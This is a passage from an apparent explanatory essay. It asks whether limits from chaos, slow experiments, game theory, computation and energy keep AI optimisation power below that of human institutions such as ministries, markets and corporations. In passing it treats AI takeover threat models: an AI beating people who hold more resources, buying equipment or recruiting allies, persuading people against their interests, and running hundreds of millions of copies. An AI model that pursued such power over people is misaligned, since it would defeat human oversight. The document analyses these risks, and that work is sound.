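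But Vonich and Hakim chose the starting states with hindsight, and they acknowledge that they have no way to find such states in real time. Similarly, someone who has watched a pinball's path can search for a launch that reproduces it, but this does not help to predict the next game. Finding the right starting state in real time would be very difficult because of the precision required. In GraphCast, after an initial settling period, the difference between two nearly identical forecasts doubles about once a day. Over four weeks, that would multiply an error by about 270 million.

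The tuning also compensated for some of GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim ran the adjusted states in another model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21 per cent for forecasts four days ahead, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

The result still challenges the traditional limit. GraphCast's grid points are one degree apart, roughly 100 kilometres at the equator, so it cannot represent small eddies. If errors in those eddies ruined every forecast of large weather systems within two weeks, no starting state on such a grid should have matched the real weather for nearly a month. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small eddies may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

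The tuning may instead have exploited quirks of the neural network, much as changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Vonich and Hakim think this is unlikely, partly because the average adjustment formed a physically sensible pattern, a stronger circulation of air in the tropics. Their case is also stronger because the starting state contained only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather it had to reproduce.

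In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a simplified mathematical system in which 8 slow, large-scale variables interact with 256 fast, small-scale ones. A network given only the large-scale variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times as accurately as a network given everything. It had learned the average effect of the small-scale variables but not their instability, so its errors grew at about one-eighth of the true rate. Slow error growth in an AI weather model is therefore weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

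So the two-week figure is no longer a secure limit on forecasts of large weather systems, but nobody has yet shown how to forecast a month ahead without hindsight.

Another supposed limit on forecasting has failed more clearly. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now rival physics-based forecasts after training on about 40 years of data. The estimate applied only to forecasting by finding a past day almost identical to today and seeing what happened next. Neural networks instead learn patterns that apply even to days unlike any in the records.

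### Steering a chaotic system

An agent can sometimes get the result it wants without predicting far ahead. Heninger observes that expert pinball players mostly avoid the bumpers. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that control usually works this way, because avoiding a difficult situation takes less skill than escaping one.

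Controlling a chaotic system can even be easier than predicting it, if the agent can keep making corrections. Suppose that a player could locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and give it a small nudge. The error would grow to around half a millimetre by the next bumper, and the next nudge could correct it. The player could then keep the ball bouncing for as long as they liked, even though they couldn't say where an uncorrected ball would be after four more bounces. (By the information limit on control described earlier, the player needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce.)

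Chaos also amplifies the effects of small actions. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used small engine burns and several passes of the Moon to redirect a spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet it had not been built to visit. They could do this because they knew the laws of motion very accurately and could track the spacecraft throughout.

For this kind of control, the agent must predict the effect of each nudge until it can make the next one, and it loses control soon after it loses contact with the system. Another agent that can make corrections more often might also undo its work. An AI that could not predict next month's weather therefore could not use a single nudge now to cause a storm on a particular day that month, but it could still protect a city from storms by building better drains.

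Chaos also doesn't prevent people from predicting averages. A casino can estimate its profit for the year accurately without knowing where any roulette ball will land. And people don't need to know which outcome will occur if their plan works for every likely one.

### Waiting for experiments

Thinking faster does not make a slow experiment finish sooner. Suppose that developing a drug requires five successful two-year trials, each depending on the result of the one before. A team that ran three failed trials for every successful one, one at a time, would need 40 years. An AI that chose only successful trials would still need at least ten years.

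*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) turns this argument into a formal bound. If reaching a goal requires n* successful tests in sequence, and each takes time τ, no agent can reach it in less than n* × τ.

Luuk also models how much time intelligence can save. In the model, an agent chooses ideas to test from a pool in which a fraction r would work. With probability β, which represents the agent's intelligence, it chooses the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing an idea that works is therefore

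β + (1 − β)r.

If half of all ideas would work, an agent with a β of 0.9 has a 0.95 chance of success and an agent with a β of 0.1 has a 0.55 chance, so the first agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in 100 would work, the chances are 0.901 and 0.109, and the first agent is 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed the ratio of the two βs, 0.9/0.1 = 9, however rare good ideas are.

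That ceiling depends entirely on the two values of β. Comparing with an agent whose β is 0.0009 would raise it to a thousandfold, and nobody knows what β a human research team has. The minimum time does not depend on β, because it applies even to an agent that always makes the best choice.

In Luuk's simulations, each successful test could make new ideas available for testing. When a test took 100 units of time, the agent with a β of 0.1 needed 8,753 units on average to finish, and the agent with a β of 0.9 needed 979. An agent that always chose the best available idea still needed 902. In a somewhat simpler problem where a test took one unit, an agent that chose this way needed 9.4.

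The bound depends on Luuk's assumption that n* is a property of the problem and not of the agent, but an agent can often reduce the number of tests by designing better ones. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated, and a laboratory test takes a day. Testing the bottles one by one could take 999 days. A cleverer agent numbers the bottles from 0 to 999 in binary, using ten digits. For each digit, it mixes samples from all the bottles that have a 1 in that position and tests the mixture. A positive result means the contaminated bottle's number has a 1 there, and a negative result means it has a 0, so ten tests identify the bottle. No test depends on another's result, so the laboratory can run them all on the same day.

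Luuk accepts that a superintelligent agent might find ways to test several hypotheses at once, but replies that it would first have to check by experiment that a new method works. That is often true, but the agent needs to check the method only once and can then reuse it. Luuk's reply about running tests in parallel is stronger. Parallel tests produce more results per day, but they do not shorten a single test that has to run for years. In the bottle example, the agent still has to wait one day.

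An agent may be able to replace a slow test with a faster one. HIV drug researchers, for example, measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see how long the patients live. But such substitutes can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to save lives. In a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

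Theory can also make some tests unnecessary. Engineers can calculate a spacecraft's route from known laws without trying every possible route. Luuk points out that theories themselves need confirmation, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. But an agent that wants to achieve a goal, rather than confirm a theory, can act on an unconfirmed theory and accept the risk of being wrong.

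Proving that a goal needs n* sequential tests requires ruling out every way to reach it with fewer, just as proving a lower bound in complexity theory requires ruling out every faster algorithm. The argument is strongest where the goal includes a delay, such as showing directly that a treatment still works after ten years. It is weakest for software, where an AI can run many tests a second, and Luuk treats purely digital domains as an exception.

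### Perfect opponents and real ones

Some games put an exact limit on how well any player can do. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the team did not have to examine them all. Proving that a player can avoid losing only requires finding one safe reply to each move the opponent might make. They did this for both players, and used a database of every position with ten or fewer pieces to settle the endings. A superintelligence can do no better than draw against an opponent that follows the proof.

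This theorem offers little protection to people who don't play perfectly. A stronger player can beat them by steering the game into positions where they are likely to make mistakes. The limit on an AI's results then depends on its opponents' skill as well as on the rules.

Chess shows how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources. In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four handicap games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. It gave him a different advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves, and won the match by 2½ points to 1½. More recently, versions of Leela Chess Zero have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Another version starts without its queen and still beats many amateurs.

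A perfect player would almost certainly win every game with an extra queen, so the program's victories depend on human mistakes. People do better with more time to think, and a big enough advantage is decisive. A program left with only its king against a king and queen will lose to anyone who knows the standard method, however deeply it calculates. Similarly, people who control far more money, equipment and territory than an AI may be safe from it if they use their advantage competently. But a chess player can't bring in pieces from outside the game, whereas an AI might be able to buy equipment or recruit allies.

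### Are people already near the ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outcomes of some important tasks are too random for anyone to do much better than people already do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

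The idea of a ceiling on forecasting has a precise form. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability p given all the information available, a forecaster who says q has an expected score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

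The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster, so none can have an expected score below p(1 − p). If p is 0.7, the best possible expected score is 0.21. A person who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, so a superintelligence could improve on it by only 0.01.

But p depends on what the forecaster can find out. If a government has already made a decision in secret, an AI that notices the preparations may be able to move its estimate close to 0 or 1, where the minimum score is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is a prediction about how much useful information trained people miss, and the formula cannot show whether it is true. In the summer of 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. That ranking compares forecasters with one another, so it does not show how close any of them is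 to the best possible score.

Persuasion has no comparable formula, and nobody has worked out the most that any speaker could achieve with a given listener. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion is therefore also a prediction. Testing it requires comparing AI with trained persuaders on requests that go against the listener's interests.

The unpredictability of individual people also does not prove an upper bound on an AI's power to influence them. Chaos might prevent an AI from predicting exactly what a particular person will say or do, but a good salesperson can persuade people without such predictions, and so could an AI that can watch how someone reacts and adjust its next sentence.

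## How much optimisation power do large human institutions have?

A ceiling on AI is reassuring only if it lies near or below the level of human institutions (premise 5). There is no accepted way to measure that level. Economists record what a company spends and sells, and psychologists test how well small groups solve puzzles, but neither shows how strongly a company or a ministry steers events. Researchers have estimated the computation in people's brains, studied how performance changes with group size, and modelled markets and bureaucracies as computers. We can also estimate how unlikely an institution's achievements were. These methods measure different things, and nobody knows how to convert one result into another.

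### Counting brains

Genewein and colleagues use a definition of superintelligence that requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Without the 2010 limit, the experts could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. This team is convenient to measure, but we first need an estimate of how many operations one brain performs.

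Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The main method of estimation starts with the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. If it takes 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each signal's effect, the whole brain needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match what a brain can do, and gives a probability of under 10 per cent that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

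A separate check uses the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's limit allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second on 20 watts. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing the equivalent of more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight.

These are estimates of how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. They don't measure how many operations a brain performs or the minimum needed to do the same job. Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

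For a team of 30,000 experts who each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years, the total working time is

30,000 × 10 × 2,000 × 3,600 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹² seconds.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If a brain is equivalent to only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the total is 2 × 10²⁵, and at 10¹⁷ it is 2 × 10²⁹. The assumptions about working hours matter much less, because counting every hour, including sleep, would multiply the total by only 4.4.

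The calculation roughly estimates the team's total computation, but much of that computation cannot go into the task. Brains use much of their capacity for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and they are badly suited to some kinds of work. A person who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper uses 300 seconds of brain time, nominally 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, on a job that a computer can do in a few operations.

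The experts' tools are just as hard to count. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, ran at about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the standard test. In ten years it would have performed around 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.04 per cent of the team's nominal total, but it would have been far more useful for simulating an aircraft wing than 30,000 people calculating by hand.

Headcount is also a poor guide to what an institution can achieve. Walmart has about 2.1 million employees. At 2,000 hours each, their brains supply about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, seven times as much as the expert team supplies in a decade. Nobody would expect them to solve a hard scientific problem seven times as well as the team, because they mostly work on separate tasks in separate shops and most have no training in science.

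### What happens as a group grows

How much a larger group helps depends on the task. If a job consists of independent pieces, such as inspecting a million houses, 30,000 people can do it about 30,000 times as fast as one, but few jobs divide that neatly. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that if a fraction s of a job has to be done in sequence, extra processors can never speed it up by more than a factor of 1/s. The same limit applies to people, so if 5 per cent of a project has to be done in sequence, an unlimited workforce finishes at most 20 times as fast as one person.

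Other jobs need only one person to have the right idea, if the others recognise it. If each member independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the idea, a group of 30 finds it 3 per cent of the time and a group of 3,000 finds it 95 per cent. The gain is smaller if the members learned the same methods and so tend to fail together.

On tasks where a group can do no better than its best member, a larger group has an advantage only because its best member is likely to be more able. If ability is normally distributed, the best of 100 people is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. Each hundredfold increase in group size adds less than the one before.

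A 1999 chess game is the best-known test of a very large group on a task that is hard to divide. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Four young players recommended moves, the strongest volunteers analysed positions together on a public forum, and the World had a day to choose each move. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months.

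The game was close for a long time, and Kasparov said that he had never put so much effort into another. The World probably played much better than most of its members could have done alone. But it is hard to say how much of that came from the number of players, because members used chess programs, Kasparov could read their forum, there were accusations of vote-rigging near the end, and it was a single game. Still, it shows that 50,000 people with plenty of time did not reliably outplay one exceptional person.

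Under better conditions, a group can beat its best member. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave students a code-breaking puzzle in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. Groups of three, four or five solved it more efficiently than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

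Anita Woolley and colleagues asked in 2010 whether some groups are generally cleverer than others, as some people are. They gave varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and in the first experiment a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. That factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or the intelligence of its cleverest member. It was more strongly related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the talking.

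Other psychologists disputed both findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several such studies in 2017 and found little support for a single general factor. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported experiments in which members' individual intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Woolley's team replied in 2021 with a pooled analysis of 1,356 groups that again supported a general factor. Both sides compared small groups with one another, so extending either result to a ministry of 30,000 people would be a guess.

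Communication is harder in large organisations than in small groups. A group of five has 10 pairs of people who might need to talk, while one of 30,000 has about 450 million. Hierarchies reduce the number of conversations, but they also filter what leaders hear. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post that describes corporations as a kind of AI, says that they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it poorly. If each of five successive managers passed on half of what mattered, the person at the top would receive about 3 per cent of it.

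The largest body of evidence on how scale affects results comes from research spending. A 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results across the American economy. By their measure, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was not growing any faster.

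Some of that loss comes from duplication, since two teams that pursue the same discovery produce it only once. Economists often model this by supposing that S researchers do as much useful work as S^λ researchers would if nobody duplicated anything, with λ below 1. If λ is 0.75, a 23-fold increase in researchers yields a 10.5-fold increase in useful work. Even a 10.5-fold increase should have greatly accelerated growth unless each discovery had also become harder to make, perhaps because researchers had made the easier ones first. Bloom's team mainly documents this rise in difficulty. Because the problems changed as the groups grew, the figures do not directly measure how well large groups think.

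### Markets and bureaucracies as computers

Institutions also process information in ways that no member carries out or understands. Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that markets and bureaucracies are the same kind of system as AI. Both reduce a complicated world to a few standard inputs, such as prices or the boxes on a form, and then respond to patterns in them. A market can set a price for wheat without any theory of what drives that price. A bureaucracy can process millions of tax returns because its clerks follow rules and ignore most differences between taxpayers.

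This explains how institutions can outperform the people in them, and why they make mistakes that any sensible person would avoid. Danzig observes that senior officials can add a layer of judgement that the rules lack. The comparison is qualitative, though. To quantify an institution's processing, we would need to know what problem it was solving and how much computation that problem required.

The most careful attempt to do this concerns the Soviet economy. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asks how long a computer would take to find the best plan for the whole country. In the simplest version, the planners give each product a weight and maximise the weighted sum of everything produced, within limits on labour, materials and machines. This is a linear programming problem. With n quantities to choose, m limits and a tolerable error of ε, the best general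 methods known to Shalizi were guaranteed to finish in a time proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε).

If the number of limits grows along with the number of quantities, the time grows as n^3.5.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously supposes that a desktop computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to specify where each product goes. With 1,000 locations, the plan has to set 12 billion quantities, and the computation takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long. The desktop would need roughly a thousand years to compute one plan.

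Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the computing time depends only on the logarithm of the error. As far as anyone knows, planners would also save no time by setting only the prices and leaving firms to trade, because finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan. Real production is even harder to plan because it involves fixed costs. An aeroplane, for example, costs nearly as much to fly half empty as full, and no general method can quickly find the best plan when there are many such costs. The planners would also need honest reports from factory managers who had reasons to lie, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each product.

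The figure of a thousand years is less solid than these other difficulties. The formula gives an upper bound on the time that certain algorithms take, not a lower bound on the time the problem requires. For 12 million quantities, n^3.5 is about 6 × 10²⁴, far more steps than any desktop performs in a few minutes, yet Shalizi reports that commercial software could already solve problems of that size in minutes. It can do so because, in practical problems, each product uses only a few of the others. Some of that advantage might survive at 12 billion quantities, although Shalizi doubts that the economy would split into separate parts, since everything requires labour. Algorithms also improve. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, and that better algorithms contributed far more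 to this than faster computers.

Market economies distribute billions of goods, but they do not find the best plan, so their scale does not show that they perform an enormous optimisation every day. Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, compares two models of a market. In the textbook model, an imaginary auctioneer finds one set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. In the other, people meet in small groups and trade whenever they can all gain. Axtell argues that the auctioneer's task is implausibly hard, whereas the number of trades in the decentralised model grows only in proportion to the number of traders and the square of the number of goods. With a thousand times as many goods, the decentralised market would need a million times as many trades, many of which could happen at once, while the central plan would need 30 billion times as much work.

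A market is quick because it solves an easier problem than the textbook one, much as a delivery company accepts a good route instead of finding the best one. In Axtell's model, different people pay different prices for the same thing, wealth shifts between traders along the way, and the outcome depends on who happened to meet whom first. Ghosal and Porter add that the model assumes a lot of information within each bargaining group, so real trading may be less efficient.

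Some versions of the textbook problem may be too hard for anyone to solve. Chen and Teng (2009), in *Spending is not Easier than Trading*, discuss markets in which each person wants goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If people bring goods to exchange, even approximately balanced prices are PPAD-hard to compute, which means at least as hard as a family of problems that always have solutions but that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If people with the same preferences bring money instead, a polynomial-time method exists. *Can Markets Compute Equilibria?*, from the International Monetary Fund, describes the argument that markets cannot realistically find prices that computers cannot. The hardness depends on an unproved conjecture. If the problem really is hard, that would limit an AI that tried to set every price as much as it limits a market.

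Most coordination in modern economies happens inside firms, through planning rather than trade. Shalizi explains that firms can plan because each does so for a limited area and has a fairly simple goal, profit. An AI that took over the planning of one company would therefore face a much smaller problem than the Soviet planners did.

### Judging by results

We could measure the optimisation power of institutions by what they accomplish, without considering how they work. On 20 July 1969, for example, two Americans landed on the Moon through a programme that employed about 400,000 people at its peak. We could estimate how improbable that outcome was and convert the probability into bits, but as with the Rubik's Cube, the score would depend on what we suppose would have happened by default.

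One possible default is chance. The landing craft's guidance computer had a fixed memory of 36,864 words, each 15 bits long, so filling it at random would produce the actual contents once in 2⁵⁵²⁹⁶⁰ tries on average. By this measure, writing the program alone would count for about 553,000 bits. The true score would be lower because many other programs would also have worked, but nobody knows how many.

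A more sensible default might be a world in which the American government had never started the programme. If we guess that somebody would still have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the Moon by the end of 1969, the government's optimisation power is about 10 bits. If we think the Soviet Union had a 1 in 10 chance, the figure falls to about 3.3 bits. We could also measure from the month before the launch. Neil Armstrong later recalled thinking that the chance of landing on that attempt was about even, which leaves about 1 bit.

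None of these scores is wrong, but a ceiling of 100 bits on AI would be far below the Moon landing's score on the first scale and far above it on the others. To use such a ceiling in premise 5, we would have to score the institution and the AI against the same default and over the same set of outcomes.

Where events repeat, the default is easier to estimate. Bill Miller's fund at the investment company Legg Mason beat the main American share index every year from 1991 to 2005. If each year was a coin toss, the chance of this was 1 in 32,768, which counts as 15 bits. But thousands of managers had been trying for decades, so such a run by one of them was much less surprising. Institutions that we notice for their success raise the same difficulty, because we rarely count the similar ones that failed.

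The score also requires a ranking of outcomes, and an institution may not have one. Suppose that three ministers decide by majority vote whether to build a road, a hospital or a dam. The first prefers them in that order, the second prefers the hospital, then the dam, then the road, and the third prefers the dam, then the road, then the hospital. Two of the three prefer the road to the hospital, two prefer the hospital to the dam, and two prefer the dam to the road. A majority would therefore prefer something else whatever they build, so their votes give no ranking from which to calculate bits. A company with one owner who wants profit comes closer to having a ranking of its own.

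### Are corporations already superintelligences?

Some writers regard institutions as the first superhuman AIs, and so think the comparison between AI and institutions is backwards. Kuipers (2012) calls corporations artificial creatures that act as intelligent agents in society. He considers the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small, and wants people to pay more attention to making corporations behave responsibly.

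*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes the case more fully. Economists describe organisations as having preferences, and organisations are often vastly better than any individual at achieving them. Many try to become more capable by hiring analysts, buying computers and funding AI research. The essay implies that if self-improving superhuman intelligence is dangerous, people have been living with that danger for some time.

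The essay reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who has written about AI risk, objected to calling organisations superintelligent. He wanted to reserve the word "superintelligence" for something at least as good as people at almost every skill, and an oil company, for example, is not also the best composer, mathematician and stock trader. An organisation's thinking also happens in human brains, which must fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The essay answers that we should judge an organisation only by the skills its goals require, and that many organisations also have warehouses full of computers.

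Yudkowsky objects that on many problems a corporation cannot think better than its best members. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work to which he contributed, accepts that corporations are superhuman at mental work that many people can do in parallel. On other tasks, it says their ability ranges from worse than an ordinary human's to equal to a very good human's.

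AISafety.info makes a similar distinction using terms from Bostrom. A company can design every part of a smartphone, which makes it a limited example of collective superintelligence. It lacks speed superintelligence, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. It also lacks quality superintelligence. Einstein invented general relativity, but AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to do so.

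The claim about speed is hard to dispute, but there is less evidence for the claim about quality. Kasparov's win fits it, but Laughlin's code-breaking groups beat their best members, though only on a puzzle. The example of the physicists is a thought experiment, and it leaves out the advantage large institutions have in recruiting. A university that can recruit from the whole world isn't limited to average physicists and may find an Einstein.

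The two sides may also be discussing different things, one how well institutions think and the other how much they can achieve. A commenter on the essay about organisations objected that they suffer from severe diminishing returns, and another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." An army can conquer a country without any original thinking, because it has weapons, supplies and people who obey orders. Optimisation power includes those resources, so an institution could have a lot of it even if Yudkowsky is right about how well institutions think.

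The answer also depends on whether an institution's machines count as part of it. In 1997 IBM beat Kasparov at chess by building Deep Blue, though none of its employees could have beaten him. The essay counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, so by its definition IBM was then a better chess player than any human. By the same reasoning, a company that built a superintelligence tomorrow would itself become a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting their experts to the technology of 2010. Premise 5 needs a similar cutoff date, because an institution that uses AI may become more powerful every time the AI improves.

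## How do the known limits compare with human institutions?

Premise 5 is that the ceiling on AI is near or below the level of human institutions. We can test this roughly by comparing the limits on computers, measured in FLOP, with the team of 30,000 experts, whose ten years of brain time came to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Ten years of expert thought in kilowatt-hours

Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so they would need 2 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 60 gigawatt-hours, to perform the team's operations. A one-gigawatt data centre uses that much in two and a half days. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $6 million. Forethought derives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule from Landauer's limit. At that efficiency, the same operations would take 20 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car uses to drive 100 kilometres.

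These figures rise and fall in proportion to the estimate for one brain, which is very uncertain.

| FLOP/s to match one brain | FLOP for the whole team | Energy with today's chips | Time in a one-gigawatt data centre today | Energy at Forethought's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 GWh | 36 minutes | 0.2 kWh |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 60 GWh | 2.5 days | 20 kWh |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 6,000 GWh | 8 months | 2,000 kWh |
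| 10²¹ | 2 × 10³³ | 60 million GWh | 6,800 years | 20 million kWh |

Carlsmith put the probability that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, the figure in the last row, at under 10 per cent. If it does take 10²¹, today's data centre could not come close to matching the team, but one at Forethought's ceiling would need only 20 hours. If it takes 10¹⁵, the central estimate, a data centre at the ceiling could perform the operations of more than 400 million such teams in a year. The physical limits on computation are therefore far too high to support premise 5.

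### Why equal operations do not mean equal results

The table compares only operations. Without a suitable program, 60 gigawatt-hours of computing would produce nothing useful, and nobody has a program that can do everything 30,000 experts can do. Even such a program would have to wait for the results of slow experiments.

It is also unclear how much extra operations help, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can give a definitive answer yet. They consider two possibilities. If capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, exponential growth in compute brings exponential growth in capabilities. But if each equal step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last, the same growth brings only steady progress.

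Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* tries to avoid this question by assuming that AI becomes as capable as a person but no more so. Training such an AI would take far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates of how much each would take, the essay calculates that whoever trained the first one, in about 2036, could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

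Hundreds of millions of copies of an AI would not necessarily achieve more than a ministry, because they would tend to share the same blind spots and might all fail together. But Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI can copy its memories along with its code, and that similar AIs can pool what they learn directly. People have to put what they know into words, which is slower and loses detail. The essay shows that AI could rival institutions in numbers without being cleverer than people, if somebody first builds an AI that can do a person's intellectual work.

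### Is the brain already close to the limit?

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is five times what today's chips get, but only about 1/600,000 of Forethought's ceiling. Yudkowsky similarly claimed in 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit.

Jacob Cannell disputed this in 2022 in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay. He argues that the size of the gap affects how fast AI could move beyond human level. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, hardware could keep improving at current rates for perhaps two decades after matching the brain, and AIs that designed better hardware might achieve the same gains much sooner. If the brain is already near the practical limit, hardware that matched it would already have made most of the possible improvement.

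Cannell thinks the gap is small because a practical computer needs far more energy than Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2 per bit erased. By his account, erasing a bit reliably takes about one electronvolt, or some 50 times that minimum. A synapse also does something closer to a multiplication than a single bit flip, and sending signals uses more energy than the logic does.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that physics does not require these losses. A memory may need a lot of energy to hold a bit securely, but it doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. There is no minimum amount of energy needed to move a bit. Cannell answers that avoiding the losses would take reversible circuits or light signals, which he considers too bulky for the fine wiring inside a chip. He says his claim covers only conventional computers.

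Two physicists consulted by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel notes that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than the limit requires to send a simple message. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert similarly notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its length. Neither remark refutes Cannell, who accepts that exotic computers could eventually be more efficient than brains.

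Who is right hardly matters for premise 5, because a limit on efficiency does not limit total computation. The experts' brains use 20 watts each, or 12 gigawatt-hours in total over their working hours. If computers could match the brain's efficiency but never exceed it, a one-gigawatt data centre could do the team's ten years of thinking in 12 hours. This calculation does not depend on how many FLOP a brain performs. All eight billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, much less than the world's power stations produce.

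Efficient hardware can also run an inefficient method. Neurons are too slow to run thousands of steps in sequence in a fraction of a second, so evolution could not have used any method that needs that many to recognise a face that quickly. Cannell believes that the brain's software is efficient too, but concedes that his case for this is softer and less quantitative. His argument is mainly about how suddenly AI could improve on existing computers, and even if it succeeds, it leaves room for AI to become much more powerful than any institution.

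### How much better could software become?

Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a person's brain performs as they grow up. It projects that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, people would learn with 100,000 times less computation, so software could still improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

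Forethought then argues that the brain is not the most efficient learner possible. People spend little of their time on focused study, and they could learn from much better material. Evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search, and those methods have to work within the limits of living tissue. In an earlier paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate these further gains at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is then 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

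Forethought says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The GPT-6 figure was a projection from March 2025. The figure for a human lifetime leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its structure before any learning began.

Taken literally, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would reduce a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is as many operations as one brain performs in under two minutes. Learning so much with so little computation is hard to imagine, though nobody has proved it impossible. Some of the gains might appear only in very large training runs.

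If we accept the estimate, only the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain apply to our team of experts. We already assumed software as good as a brain's when we calculated the team's total. Forethought's figures are also for learning, and the gains in applying what a system has learned could differ. Adding Forethought's estimates for chips and for energy on Earth to the 12 orders of magnitude for software gives 23.

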